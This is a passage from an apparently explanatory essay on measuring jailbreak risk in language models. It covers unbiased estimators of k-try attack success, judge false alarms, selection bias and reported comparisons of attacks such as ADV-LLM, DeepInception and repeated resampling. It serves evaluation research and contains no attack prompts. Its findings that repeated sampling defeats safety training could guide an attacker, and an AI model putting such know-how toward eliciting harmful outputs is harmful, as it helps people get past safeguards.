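*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in measuring pass@k, the rate at which OpenAI's programming model Codex solved a task at least once in k attempts. Pass@k has the same formula as the average k-try risk, with a correct program in place of a harmful answer. The plug-in estimate was consistently too low, and the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k. The paper explains that the estimate amounts to drawing k responses from the pool of n and putting each one back before the next draw. The same response can then be drawn many times, so the k draws are not k independent responses from the model.

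The bias also makes results depend on how many responses the tester draws. Chen and colleagues warn that a programming model can seem better simply because the tester drew more samples. In a safety test, more samples make the model seem riskier, which puts the more careful developer at a disadvantage. If two companies tested the same model on the same prompt, one with ten responses and the other with 100, the second would on average report nearly five times the risk.

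Errors of this kind appear in measurements on safety tests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 159 HarmBench requests with every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they compared the measured ASR@1,000 with a plug-in estimate from 100 attempts per request. The estimate was too low in 11 cases, and in the twelfth both figures were 100%. The average error was 12 percentage points, and in the worst case the estimate was 65.4% and the measured rate was 88.0%. With ten attempts per request, a plug-in estimate of ASR@50 was 70.6% in one case, against a measured 93.3%. Each attempt in this study redrew the attacker's prompt and the judge's verdict along with the model's response, so p belongs to a request under a given attack rather than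 to one fixed prompt, but the formula and its bias are the same. Feng and colleagues add that two earlier studies of repeated jailbreak attempts used this estimate or an equivalent one.

The error is much smaller when the tester doesn't extrapolate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) tested plug-in estimates of the average of pass@1 through pass@k on mathematics and science questions that models had answered 80 times each. When k was no larger than the number of answers used, the average error was below one percentage point on all three sets of questions. For larger k, it was between 2.4 and 4.6 points.

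### Averaging over every group of k

If the number of responses n is at least the number of tries k, the k-try risk can be estimated without bias. Suppose a tester has ten responses and wants the 5-try risk. The tester could record 1 if any of the first five is harmful and 0 otherwise. This is one run of the five-try experiment, so its expected value is exactly the 5-try risk. The same is true for any other group of five. Averaging the results across groups also gives an unbiased estimate, even though the groups overlap.

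The average over all groups needs no enumeration. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k responses from n, and if c responses are harmful, C(n - c, k) of those choices avoid every harmful one. The estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one harmful response:

1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

If n - c is smaller than k, every group of k responses includes at least one harmful response, so the estimate is 1. With one harmful response in ten, C(9, 5) is 126 and C(10, 5) is 252, so the estimated 5-try risk is 1 - 126/252 = 0.5. The plug-in estimate from the same data is 0.41.

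Chen and colleagues use this formula for pass@k, with n = 200 and k up to 100. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so they don't compute it directly. The ratio in the formula simplifies to a short product with one factor for each harmful response. With two harmful responses out of 200, the product is (100/200) × (99/199), or 0.249, and the estimated 100-try risk is 0.751.

In that example, the plug-in estimate would hit the true 0.634 because two in 200 is exactly the invented prompt's harm probability, while the better formula overshoots. But the tester doesn't know that his sample is representative. In other runs he would see no harmful response and the better formula would give 0, or he would see one and it would give 0.5. Its higher figures after two or more harmful responses make up for those underestimates.

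An unbiased estimate can also be less accurate than a biased one. With n and k both 100, there is only one group, so the unbiased estimate is always 0 or 1. Its typical error (root mean squared error) for the invented prompt is 0.48, compared with 0.41 for the plug-in estimate, which is too low on average but varies less. A tester who cares about one prompt might reasonably prefer the plug-in. Over 300 such prompts, however, the random errors largely cancel, and the average of the unbiased estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The plug-in average has a standard deviation of only 0.02 but stays 0.16 too low, however many prompts the tester adds. Drawing more responses per prompt also reduces the unbiased estimate's typical error for one prompt, which falls to 0.30 at n = 200.

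Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, gave the general justification for averaging over groups. He proved that, for a broad class of quantities, only one unbiased estimate ignores the order of the observations, and that it has the least variance of any unbiased estimate. A tester who uses only the first k responses also gets an unbiased estimate, but wastes the information in the rest.

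All these calculations assume the judge's verdicts are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the measured one-response rate includes the judge's false alarms, in proportion to the share of answers that are harmless. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 hardly affects ASR@1, but over 100 tries it gives a prompt the model always refuses a measured risk of 9.5%. The formula above removes the statistical bias but not this error.

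### No formula works when k exceeds n

The unbiased estimate needs at least k responses, and no cleverer formula can do without them. The proof compares two polynomials in p.

Let a tester draw n responses and report whatever number he likes for each possible result. Call his report after c harmful responses T(c). His average report is the sum, over every c from 0 to n, of

T(c) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 - p)^(n - c)

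Each term in the average report is a constant times n factors, each either p or 1 - p, so the average report is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Letting the report depend on the order of the outcomes changes only the constants.

The k-try risk, 1 - (1 - p)^k, is also a polynomial in p. Its highest-power term is p^k or -p^k, so its degree is k. For k = 2, the risk is 2p - p².

The estimate is unbiased only if the two polynomials are equal for every p between 0 and 1. Their difference is then zero at infinitely many points. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so all the coefficients must match, including the coefficient of p^k. If k is larger than n, the average report has no p^k term, so no unbiased estimate exists.

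With one response per prompt, the tester must report 0 after a harmless answer to be right about a perfectly safe prompt, and 1 after a harmful answer to be right about a prompt that always produces harm. His average report is therefore p, the probability that the prompt produces a harmful answer. Plotted against p, this is a straight line, while the 2-try risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer in two tries, is a curve that lies above the line everywhere between p = 0 and p = 1.

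An evaluator could report a higher risk after every harmless answer, but the estimates would then be less accurate for prompts that never or always produce harm. For the risk of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries, the rule with the smallest possible maximum bias reports about 0.47 after a harmless answer and 1.47 after a harmful one. It would assign a risk of 0.47 to a prompt that never produces harm, and 1.47 isn't a possible probability.

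According to Lengyel, in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1950 that n yes/no outcomes allow unbiased estimates of polynomials in p up to degree n and of nothing else. Statisticians call the smallest number of observations that permits an unbiased estimate of a quantity its degree, a term that Bickel and Lehmann (1969) extended to further settings in *Unbiased Estimation in Convex Families*. The k-try risk has degree k, so an unbiased estimate of it needs at least k observations.

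Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, used the same comparison of degrees on a related problem. They consider a system that produces several candidate answers, has an inconsistent judge score each one J times, and returns the candidate with the highest average. A researcher who already has K scores per candidate wants to know how good the returned answer really is. An estimate from those scores can be unbiased whatever the judge's errors look like only if J is smaller than K. Shah and Li also calculate that when J is one below K and the errors follow a bell curve, the worst mean squared error of an unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, whereas a biased estimate can achieve 1/K.

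The proof assumes a fixed number of yes/no outcomes and no knowledge of which values of p are likely. A tester who assumes that the values of p for a set of prompts come from a shared distribution can estimate risks beyond n tries, but the estimates depend on that assumption. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities has more information than a yes/no verdict provides.

The tester can get an unbiased estimate of the k-try risk by changing the stopping rule. He keeps sampling until the first harmful response, then reports 1 if it arrived within k tries and 0 otherwise. Lengyel proves that counting tries in this way permits unbiased estimates of many functions that can't be estimated without bias from a fixed number of samples. It doesn't save much work, though. For the invented prompt, the first harmful response takes 100 tries on average, and for a prompt with p = 0 the tester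 would never stop. He could stop after k tries, since the report would be 0 by then, but a safe prompt would still require all k tries.

### The worst of k graded answers

When the judge gives graded scores, the expected maximum is a natural counterpart to the k-try risk. It is the average score of the worst answer among k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models by rewarding good answers, defines it as max@k. If every score is 0 or 1, the highest of k scores is 1 exactly when at least one answer is harmful, so the expected maximum equals the k-try risk.

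The score of a single response is an unbiased estimate of a prompt's expected harm, but on average it underestimates the expected maximum of two or more tries, unless the score never varies. Three invented prompts each have an expected harm of 0.05. For the first, 20% of answers score 0.25. For the second, 8% score 0.5 and 1% score 1. For the third, 5% score 1. All other answers score 0.

| Tries, k | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
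|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.353 | 0.401 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.817 | 0.994 |

For the second prompt at ten tries, the chance that at least one answer scores 0.5 or more is 1 - 0.91^10, or 0.611, and the chance that at least one scores 1 is 1 - 0.99^10, or 0.096. Reaching each of these levels adds 0.5 to the highest score, so the expected highest score is 0.305 + 0.048 = 0.353. The first prompt's expected highest score soon levels off, because more tries never produce anything worse than a mildly harmful answer.

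The method of averaging over groups works here too. Suppose a tester has four answers, scored 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and wants the expected maximum of two. The six possible pairs have maxima of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.667, while the mean of the four scores is 0.375. For larger samples, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest and the score in position i has weight C(i - 1, k - 1) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k in which it is the highest. The estimate again requires n to be at least k. Yes/no scores are a special case of graded scores, so the impossibility proof also applies to graded scores.

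Whether the maximum is the right measure depends partly on whether the attacker can recognise the worst answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as what results when an all-knowing judge, who has seen the tests, picks the best of k programs. Measured this way, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When they instead picked the one program of the 100 to which the model gave the highest average token probability, the figure was only 44.5%. An attacker who asks for dangerous instructions and can't tell correct ones from plausible mistakes may similarly gain much less from 100 tries than the expected maximum suggests. Other harms don't depend on anyone picking out the worst answer, such as when a chatbot urges a distressed user to hurt himself in one conversation out of 100.

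### The literal worst case is the same for every model

The expected maximum rises or stays the same as k grows. Measuring the most harmful answer a model could ever give, with no limit on k, is useless because the result is the same for almost every model and prompt.

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because e raised to any power is positive. If the decoding settings exclude no tokens, every token is therefore possible at every step, and every text that fits within the length limit has some probability of appearing. This includes the most harmful text anyone could write. The literal worst score is then the top of the judge's scale for every prompt, and the k-try risk approaches 1 as k increases without limit. (Real computers round the very smallest probabilities to zero, but a safety measure that depends on rounding would be no better.)

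The probability of a harmful response can be extremely small. If a particular harmful text of 200 tokens requires a one-in-a-million choice at every token, its probability is 1 in 10^1200. A model that can cause harm only by producing such a text has the same literal worst case as a model that complies half the time.

Limiting which tokens a model can sample makes the worst case depend on incidental choices. Joshi and colleagues explain that top-k limits are meant to keep out bizarre, improbable words. A limit of 40 can block one harmful text because a single token in it ranked 41st, yet allow a paraphrase with the same content. It also leaves up to 40^200, or about 10^320, possible answers of 200 tokens, far too many to search for the worst. Greedy decoding ideally gives only one answer per prompt, so the worst is easy to find, but most users never encounter the model at that setting.

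A useful worst case therefore needs a limit. The k-try risk and the expected maximum limit the number of tries. Another option is to set a probability threshold, ignoring outcomes rarer than, say, one in a million and measuring how bad the rest can be. Quantiles and tail averages build on this idea. The threshold has to apply to the combined probability of all answers at or above a given level of harm, because almost every individual long answer, including an ordinary refusal, is rarer than one in a million.

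A limit on cost is closer to how an attacker would think. The average number of tries to get a harmful answer is 1/p, counting the successful one. At an assumed price of one cent per response, a prompt with p = 0.01 costs the attacker $1 on average, and one with p = 0.000001 costs $10,000. Almost anyone could afford the first, while the second might deter a bored teenager but not a criminal group. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the answers, which could be far higher than the cost of the responses for a request such as a chemical recipe.

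## What can a benchmark with one response per prompt show?

One response reveals little about its prompt, but the random errors partly cancel across a benchmark's hundreds of prompts. The verdict on each prompt equals that prompt's p on average, so ASR@1, the mean of the verdicts, is an unbiased estimate of the mean p over the prompts on the list. If the tester drew the list at random from a larger population of requests, ASR@1 is also an unbiased estimate of that population's average harm probability, μ.

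The answer to a randomly drawn prompt is harmful with probability μ, so the verdict on it has variance μ(1 - μ). With m prompts, the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is the square root of μ(1 - μ)/m. For an average of 10% and 300 prompts, that is 1.7 percentage points, and about 95% of such benchmarks would give a figure between 6.6% and 13.4%. This error includes chance variation in both which prompts the tester drew and which answers the model gave. If the tester cares only about those 300 prompts, the error is smaller unless every prompt has the same p.

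One response per prompt is therefore a sensible way to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer the first time someone sends a request of this kind. A company that expects a million such requests, each sent once, can multiply ASR@1 by a million to predict the number of harmful answers. It can't use ASR@1 to predict how many requests would eventually get a harmful answer if users kept trying.

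### Three models with the same average

Suppose three models receive requests from the same population, and each has an average p of 0.1. The all-or-nothing model always complies with one request in ten and never with the others. The even model has a p of 0.1 on every request. The mixed model's values of p follow Beta(0.1, 0.9), one of a family of curves that statisticians often use for unknown probabilities. About 62% of its requests have a p below 0.01, and about 8% have a p above 0.5.

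| Tries, k | All-or-nothing model | Even model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 65.1% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.997% | 41.0% |

Each figure is the average k-try risk. Repetition doesn't change the risk for the all-or-nothing model. For the even model, the risk is 1 - 0.9^k. For the mixed model, the first answer to a request is harmless with probability 0.9. A harmless answer makes it more likely that the request has a very low p, so if every earlier answer was harmless, the second is harmless with probability 1.9/2, or 0.95, the third with probability 2.9/3, and so on. The product of the first hundred probabilities is 0.59, so the risk over 100 tries is 41%.

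A tester with one response per request can't tell which of the three models he has. Suppose he draws 300 requests at random and finds 27 harmful answers. Under all three models, a randomly drawn request gets a harmful answer with probability 0.1, so any particular sequence of verdicts with 27 harmful ones has probability 0.1^27 × 0.9^273. Because the data have the same distribution under each model, the results give him no reason to favor one model over another, whatever statistical method he uses. With a million requests, he could estimate the 10% average very precisely, but the 100-try risk could still be anywhere between 10% and almost 100%.

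Those two figures are the limits for any model with this average. If the average p is μ, the average k-try risk lies between μ and 1 - (1 - μ)^k. A low enough ASR@1 would therefore show that the risk is low even with persistent users. But guaranteeing a 100-try risk below 1% this way requires an average p of about 0.0001, and a benchmark of a few hundred prompts is far too small to establish that.

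The argument assumes that the tester has only the verdicts, but in practice he can also read the requests. If nearly all the harmful answers came from requests about copyright, that would count strongly against the even model, under which harmful answers would be equally common in every category. However, he would face the same ambiguity within the copyright requests.

### What further responses add

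A second response to each request is enough to separate these three models.

| Verdicts on two responses | All-or-nothing model | Even model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| One harmful | 0% | 18% | 9% |
| Neither harmful | 90% | 81% | 85.5% |

Among 300 requests, the tester should see about 54 split verdicts from the even model, 27 from the mixed model and none from the all-or-nothing model. A request can produce a split verdict only if its p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the number of split verdicts measures how much of the average comes from such requests.

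The percentages in the first row are the averages of p². Statisticians call the average of p the first moment of the spread, the average of p² the second moment, and so on. With n responses per request, the share of requests with exactly c harmful answers is, on average, C(n, c) times the average of p^c × (1 - p)^(n - c). When multiplied out, that expression has no power of p above p^n. The results therefore depend only on the first n moments of the spread, and adding more requests cannot distinguish two models with the same first n moments.

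In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) use this fact to work out how well one can recover a collection of unknown probabilities from a few trials of each. They estimate the moments much as one estimates the k-try risk. For the third moment, they take the share of groups of three trials in which all three succeeded, for each probability, and average these shares over the collection. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019), F. M. Lord studied this problem in the 1960s for psychological tests, where many people each answer a small number of questions.

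Two responses per request are occasionally enough to determine every request's probability of a harmful answer, p. Tian and colleagues imagine flipping each of many coins twice and getting each of the four possible sequences about a quarter of the time. Nearly all the coins must then be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would have produced more matching pairs. In the same way, if 10% of answers are harmful and only 1% of requests get two harmful answers, every request must have a p of 0.1.

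Two responses per request leave the mixed model's 100-try risk very uncertain. One model could have a p of 0.55 on two requests in 11 and never comply with the rest. Another could always comply with one request in 19 and have a p of 0.05 on the others. Both would match the mixed model's column in the table exactly, yet their 100-try risks are 18% and 99%. More responses per request narrow this range slowly. The following limits assume unlimited requests and a perfect judge, and the extreme cases are again models with only a few distinct values of p.

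| Responses per request | Lowest 100-try risk that fits the data | Highest 100-try risk that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.997% |
| 2 | 18% | 99% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% |
| 5 | 28% | 74% |

The mixed model's actual risk is 41%. Fitting a smooth curve to the counts gives a single number, but where that number falls in the range depends largely on the curve's assumed shape.

Tian and colleagues also prove that, for any method and any number of requests, there are spreads for which the average error exceeds 1/(4n), where n is the number of responses per request. With five responses per request, that is 0.05. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which one would have to shift the values of p to turn the estimated spread into the true one. Vinayak and colleagues give an example in which every true value is 0.5. An estimate that puts every value at 0.45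 is 0.05 away, while one that puts half the values at 0 and half at 1 is 0.5 away. With one response per request, that last estimate and the truth would produce identical data.

The error also depends on the method. Treating each request's observed frequency as its true p gives an error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, even with unlimited requests. Vinayak and colleagues show that choosing the spread that makes the observed counts most probable reduces the error in proportion to 1/n, as long as n is below a constant multiple of the logarithm of the number of requests, m. For somewhat larger n, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log m). No method can beat these rates by more than a constant factor. But even a small error in earth mover's distance can matter for safety, because the distance counts a shift from 0.50 to 0.55 the same as a shift from 0 to 0.05. The first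 hardly affects the risk of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries, while the second raises it from zero to 99%.

### Comparing like with like

People mostly use benchmarks to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can support such a claim only if two conditions hold. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands, the quantities the two rates are meant to estimate, are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its estimand. To state an estimand, a researcher has to say what counts as success, which population of requests matters, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how several attempts at one request combine into a single result.

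Their example of an incoherent comparison is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but would not improve the comparison. They find the same fault in Huang and colleagues' comparison of a method that draws 392 responses per prompt with one that draws a single response. The single-response method, which lost, had gone through 500 successive versions of each prompt but drawn a response only to the last. They suggest that a fairer test would draw one response to each of 392 of those versions.

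Unmodified requests, the baseline, need as many tries as the jailbreak methods they are compared with. In the original benchmark, Chu and colleagues gave the jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but sent the unmodified requests only once, and those scored 0.31. In the resampling experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat described earlier, unmodified requests scored 0.83 with 50 tries each, close to the best jailbreak method's 0.88. Most of the other jailbreak methods scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a new attack should have to beat plain resampling before anyone credits its success to more than the extra tries.

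That seems right as a rule, though the figure of 0.83 is less certain than it looks. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two studies' judges to agree on most answers, but they didn't test this, and their own judge was a classifier that has since given much higher rates than stricter methods on the same model. The experiment also used a model from 2023. It shows that comparing methods with unequal numbers of tries can make resampling look far weaker than it is, but it doesn't show that the best attack adds nothing.

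Equal numbers of tries don't guarantee a valid comparison either, because a judge can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give a harmful answer half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the expected ASR@1 is 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. The judge produces the second figure if it catches 90% of that model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, since half of 90% plus half of 30% is 60%. For the first model, the rates are 76% and 16%. Such errors can reverse a ranking. In one set of published results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

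They are also sceptical of comparisons between categories of harm. A benchmark may report a higher success rate for adult content than for crime only because its adult-content requests are milder, much as a class might do better on a beginners' test in one subject than on a graduate test in another. If the requests in each category were a sample of what users send, a difference in ASR@1 would reflect a difference in how often the model gives harmful answers in real use.

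### Rankings that reverse

The ranking of attack methods can change as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues tested ADV-LLM and text augmentation against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 159 HarmBench requests. ADV-LLM had the higher attack success rate with one try (ASR@1). By 15 tries, text augmentation was ahead, and the gap stayed wide as the number of tries increased.

| Method (target: GPT-4.1-mini) | ASR@200 | ASR@1,000 |
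|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation | 83.3% | 92.6% |

These figures use HarmBench's classifier as the judge. A second judge gave lower rates but the same order at both numbers of tries. Between 200 and 1,000 tries, ADV-LLM succeeded on about a quarter of the requests it had failed on in the first 200, and text augmentation succeeded on more than half of its own remaining requests. This is probably because ADV-LLM has a high chance of success on some requests and almost none on others, while text augmentation has a modest chance on most of them, as with the two hypothetical models earlier.

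The order also depends on the target model. With the same classifier, ADV-LLM reached 100% against Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 tries, and text augmentation reached 97.6%. ADV-LLM's developers had trained it on a closely related Llama model, which may have given it an advantage here.

Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) found another reversal. This part of their study used 50 requests from AdvBench and the open model Vicuna 7B. With one response per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of the requests. A rewriting method, which revises the prompt over several rounds, succeeded on 64%, but it could use up to 25 responses per request across five separate searches. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses per request and limited the rewriting method to one search with at most five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%.

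With only 50 requests, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is roughly nine percentage points, so chance in the selection of requests is unlikely to explain gaps of 32 and 50 points. But Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, because they didn't repeat the complete runs. They also note that the rewriting method lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two losses.

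DeepInception's rise from 32% to 66% is easier to interpret, since only the number of responses changed. If it had the same chance of success on every request, five tries would have raised the rate to about 85% (1 - 0.68^5 ≈ 0.85). If each request always gave the same result, the rate would have stayed at 32%. The observed 66% lies between the two, as expected if p varies from request to request.

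Changing the judge also changed the ranking of the attack methods. Over three models, the researchers' fine-tuned classifier counted no successes for DeepInception in 150 cases, while a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria counted 56. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the classifier counted 94 successes and the language model counted 4. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so no constant correction could convert one study's rates into another's.

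### Fifty requests, a hundred answers each

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They first took one response per request, and none counted as a success under any of their three judges. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8.

| Way of judging the answers | Requests with a success in 100 responses |
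|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The first row means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier in the second row when they measured 0.83 on the same model, so a stricter judge might have lowered their figure. Their higher temperature probably also produced more incoherent answers.

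Even the 50% depends heavily on the judge. With 100 answers per request, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce that figure for a model that never gave a harmful answer, and no one has measured this judge's error rate on the task. The manual review is therefore important evidence, and its findings largely matched the judge's on which answers were harmful. But the review was informal and relied on one author's subjective judgement, so the true share might differ noticeably from 42%.

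Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful answers improbable but not impossible. This is strictly true of any model that samples from an unrestricted softmax, so the interesting question is how probable harmful answers remain. If about half of the requests really yield a harmful answer within 100 tries, the average p could be as low as 0.7%. If p were 0.7% for every request, a benchmark that drew one response to each of the 50 requests would find no harmful answers about 70% of the time.

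## When does a single response overstate the harm?

A single verdict is an unbiased estimate of p if the tester chose the prompt before seeing the verdict. Many testers instead try a large number of prompts, keep the ones whose answers were judged harmful, and present those as the prompts that break the model. Some of these prompts produce harmful answers nearly every time, but others happened to draw one unusual answer, and testers can't distinguish the two kinds from one response per prompt. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the list also includes prompts that drew no harmful answer at all.

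### Prompts that survive a search

Suppose a tester draws one response to each prompt in a large collection and keeps the prompts whose response was harmful. A prompt with harm probability p survives with probability p, so the share of prompts he keeps is E[p] on average, where E stands for the average over the collection. To survive and then produce harm again on a fresh response, a prompt has to succeed twice in a row, which has probability p². The share of prompts that do both is E[p²]. Among the kept prompts, the expected success rate on a retest is therefore

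E[p²] / E[p]

Every kept prompt has a recorded score of 1, but in the mixed model from the previous section the retest rate is only 55%. In that model p follows Beta(0.1, 0.9), so E[p] is 0.1, E[p²] is 0.055, and the retest rate is E[p²]/E[p]. About 43% of the kept prompts have a p below 0.5 and will fail more often than they succeed. About 7% have a p below 0.1.

The ratio can also be written as μ + V/μ, where μ is the average p and V is the variance of p across the collection. The retest rate is therefore never below the average, and for a given average it rises as p varies more between prompts. Selection does find dangerous prompts in the mixed model, where the retest rate of 55% is far above the 10% average. In the even model, every prompt has a p of 0.1, so V is zero and the selected prompts are no more dangerous than the rest.

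A stricter rule for keeping prompts narrows the gap between the recorded score and the retest rate, but only if the prompts differ:

| Harmful answers in a row needed to keep a prompt | All-or-nothing model | Even model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 92% |

Each figure is the chance that a kept prompt produces harm on the next fresh response.

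This can make a useless repair look effective. Suppose a developer collects the prompts that succeeded once against the mixed model, changes something in the model's training, and sends the same prompts again. Even if the change had no effect, the success rate would fall from 100% to 55%. To measure the repair, the developer needs fresh responses from both the old model and the new one. Comparing two models has the same problem if the tester chose prompts that had worked on one of them and counts those original successes in that model's score.

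### The highest score in a set

Selection overstates the harm most when a tester reports only the worst prompt. If 1,000 prompts all have a p of 0.01 and the tester draws one response to each, the chance that at least one response is harmful is 1 - 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. The highest single score is almost certainly 1, while the highest true p is 0.01. About ten prompts will score 1, even though they have the same p as the rest.

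On average, the highest score in the set can't be lower than the highest p, so any bias is toward overstating the harm. Over many runs, the score of the prompt with the highest p averages out to that p, and in every run the highest score in the set is at least as large as that prompt's score. Economists call this kind of overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

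Sampling one response per prompt can therefore both understate and overstate harm. It can understate the worst response to a prompt, because more samples might include a more harmful one. But taking the highest score across all prompts can overstate how harmful responses to the worst prompt are on average, because that score may come from an unusually harmful response.

Drawing more responses per prompt before choosing the maximum reduces the overstatement, but slowly. With 100 responses to each of the 1,000 prompts, the highest observed frequency will usually be 5% or 6%, which is five or six times the true value. That test requires 100,000 responses.

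### Fresh responses for the selected prompts

The tester can use fewer responses by retesting only the selected prompts and estimating p from the new responses alone. Because the new responses played no part in the selection, each prompt's observed frequency is again an unbiased estimate of its p. In the example, 100 new responses to each of the ten selected prompts would yield about one harmful answer per prompt, and the tester would see that all ten were ordinary. The retest takes 1,000 responses, as many as the original search.

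The tester has to leave out the response that led him to keep the prompt. If he added it to the 100 new ones, the average frequency would be about 2%, twice the true value. He also shouldn't report the highest of the ten retest results as the p of the worst prompt, because picking the highest is a second selection and would need its own retest.

A retest can't recover the prompts that the search dropped. In the mixed model, about a quarter of the prompts with a p above 0.5 get a harmless answer on the first draw and never reach the retest. All the dropped prompts together still have an average p of 0.05. A retest gives unbiased estimates for the prompts on the list, but the worst prompt may not be among them.

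*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), by three researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, opens with a complaint about a jailbreak prompt that worked on five of ten attempts, although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80%. Both figures can be correct because an attack success rate counts requests rather than attempts, so a method could break 80% of requests with prompts that each succeed half the time. But a reader who takes 80% as the success rate of each prompt will expect the prompts to be much more reliable than they are.

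In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a panel of five judge models from five companies re-examines the original response in every apparent success, and an attempt counts only if at least four of the five rate the response as harmful. This guards against a mistaken judge, but only a new response can show whether the model would give the same answer again.

### False alarms when harm is rare

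Judge errors have their own arithmetic. Let the true positive rate, TPR, be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and let the false positive rate, FPR, be the share of harmless responses that he flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate of flagged responses that a tester should expect:

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 - p)

Suppose the probability p of a harmful response is 0.001, and the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags one harmless response in 100. The measured rate is 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the true value. About ten flags in eleven are false alarms, even though the judge is 99% accurate, because there are 999 harmless responses for every harmful one.

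With the same FPR and a TPR of 0.9, the judge overstates p when p is below about 0.09 and understates it when p is higher. At p = 0.5, for instance, the measured rate is 0.455. So a judge can seem slightly too lenient when researchers validate it on an even mixture of harmful and harmless answers, yet greatly overstate the harm of a well-trained model that seldom complies.

False alarms accumulate over repeated tries. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is given by the k-try formula with the judge's false-alarm rate in place of p. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% rate, which over 50 tries produces at least one false alarm on 39.5% of requests. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 10,000 responses.

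A judge's false alarms matter for any study that counts a request as broken after a single flagged response. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per request, Olmo 3 7B gave at least one flagged response to 17.9% of requests. A judge that wrongly flagged about one harmless response in 50,000 could have produced that figure for a model that never complied. There is no evidence that this happened, and false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the rest of their results. The same judge scored all five models, and the rate for Llama 3.2 1B was 99.5%. If the judge's false-alarm rate was about the same for every model, false alarms could account for at most about 17.9% of requests for any of them. But checking whether a judge is accurate to one part in 50,000 requires a far larger test than most validation studies attempt.

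The formula for accumulation also assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on every request. But judges often have particular weaknesses, such as flagging refusals that mention a weapon, so their false alarms are concentrated on a few requests. This lowers the share of requests with at least one false alarm. For a given average error rate, false alarms inflate ASR@k the most when they are spread evenly.

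### Eight judges on the same responses

Error rates this small would matter less if judges agreed with one another. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical responses to eight judges from earlier red-teaming papers. The responses came from two attacks on two open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 AdvBench requests each. The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses from one of the attacks by hand, using a written guideline fixed in advance.

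That attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests with Llama 2 and 5.0% with Llama 3, according to the human labels. The eight judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. They all agreed that 918 responses were not harmful and that 10 were. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had marked as harmful. Agreement on many plain refusals can hide disagreement on most of the responses that determine the score.

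The last column gives a rough estimate, calculated from the counts, of how likely each judge is to raise at least one false alarm when repeated sampling produces 100 harmless responses. The estimate assumes the judge's mistakes are independent and evenly spread.

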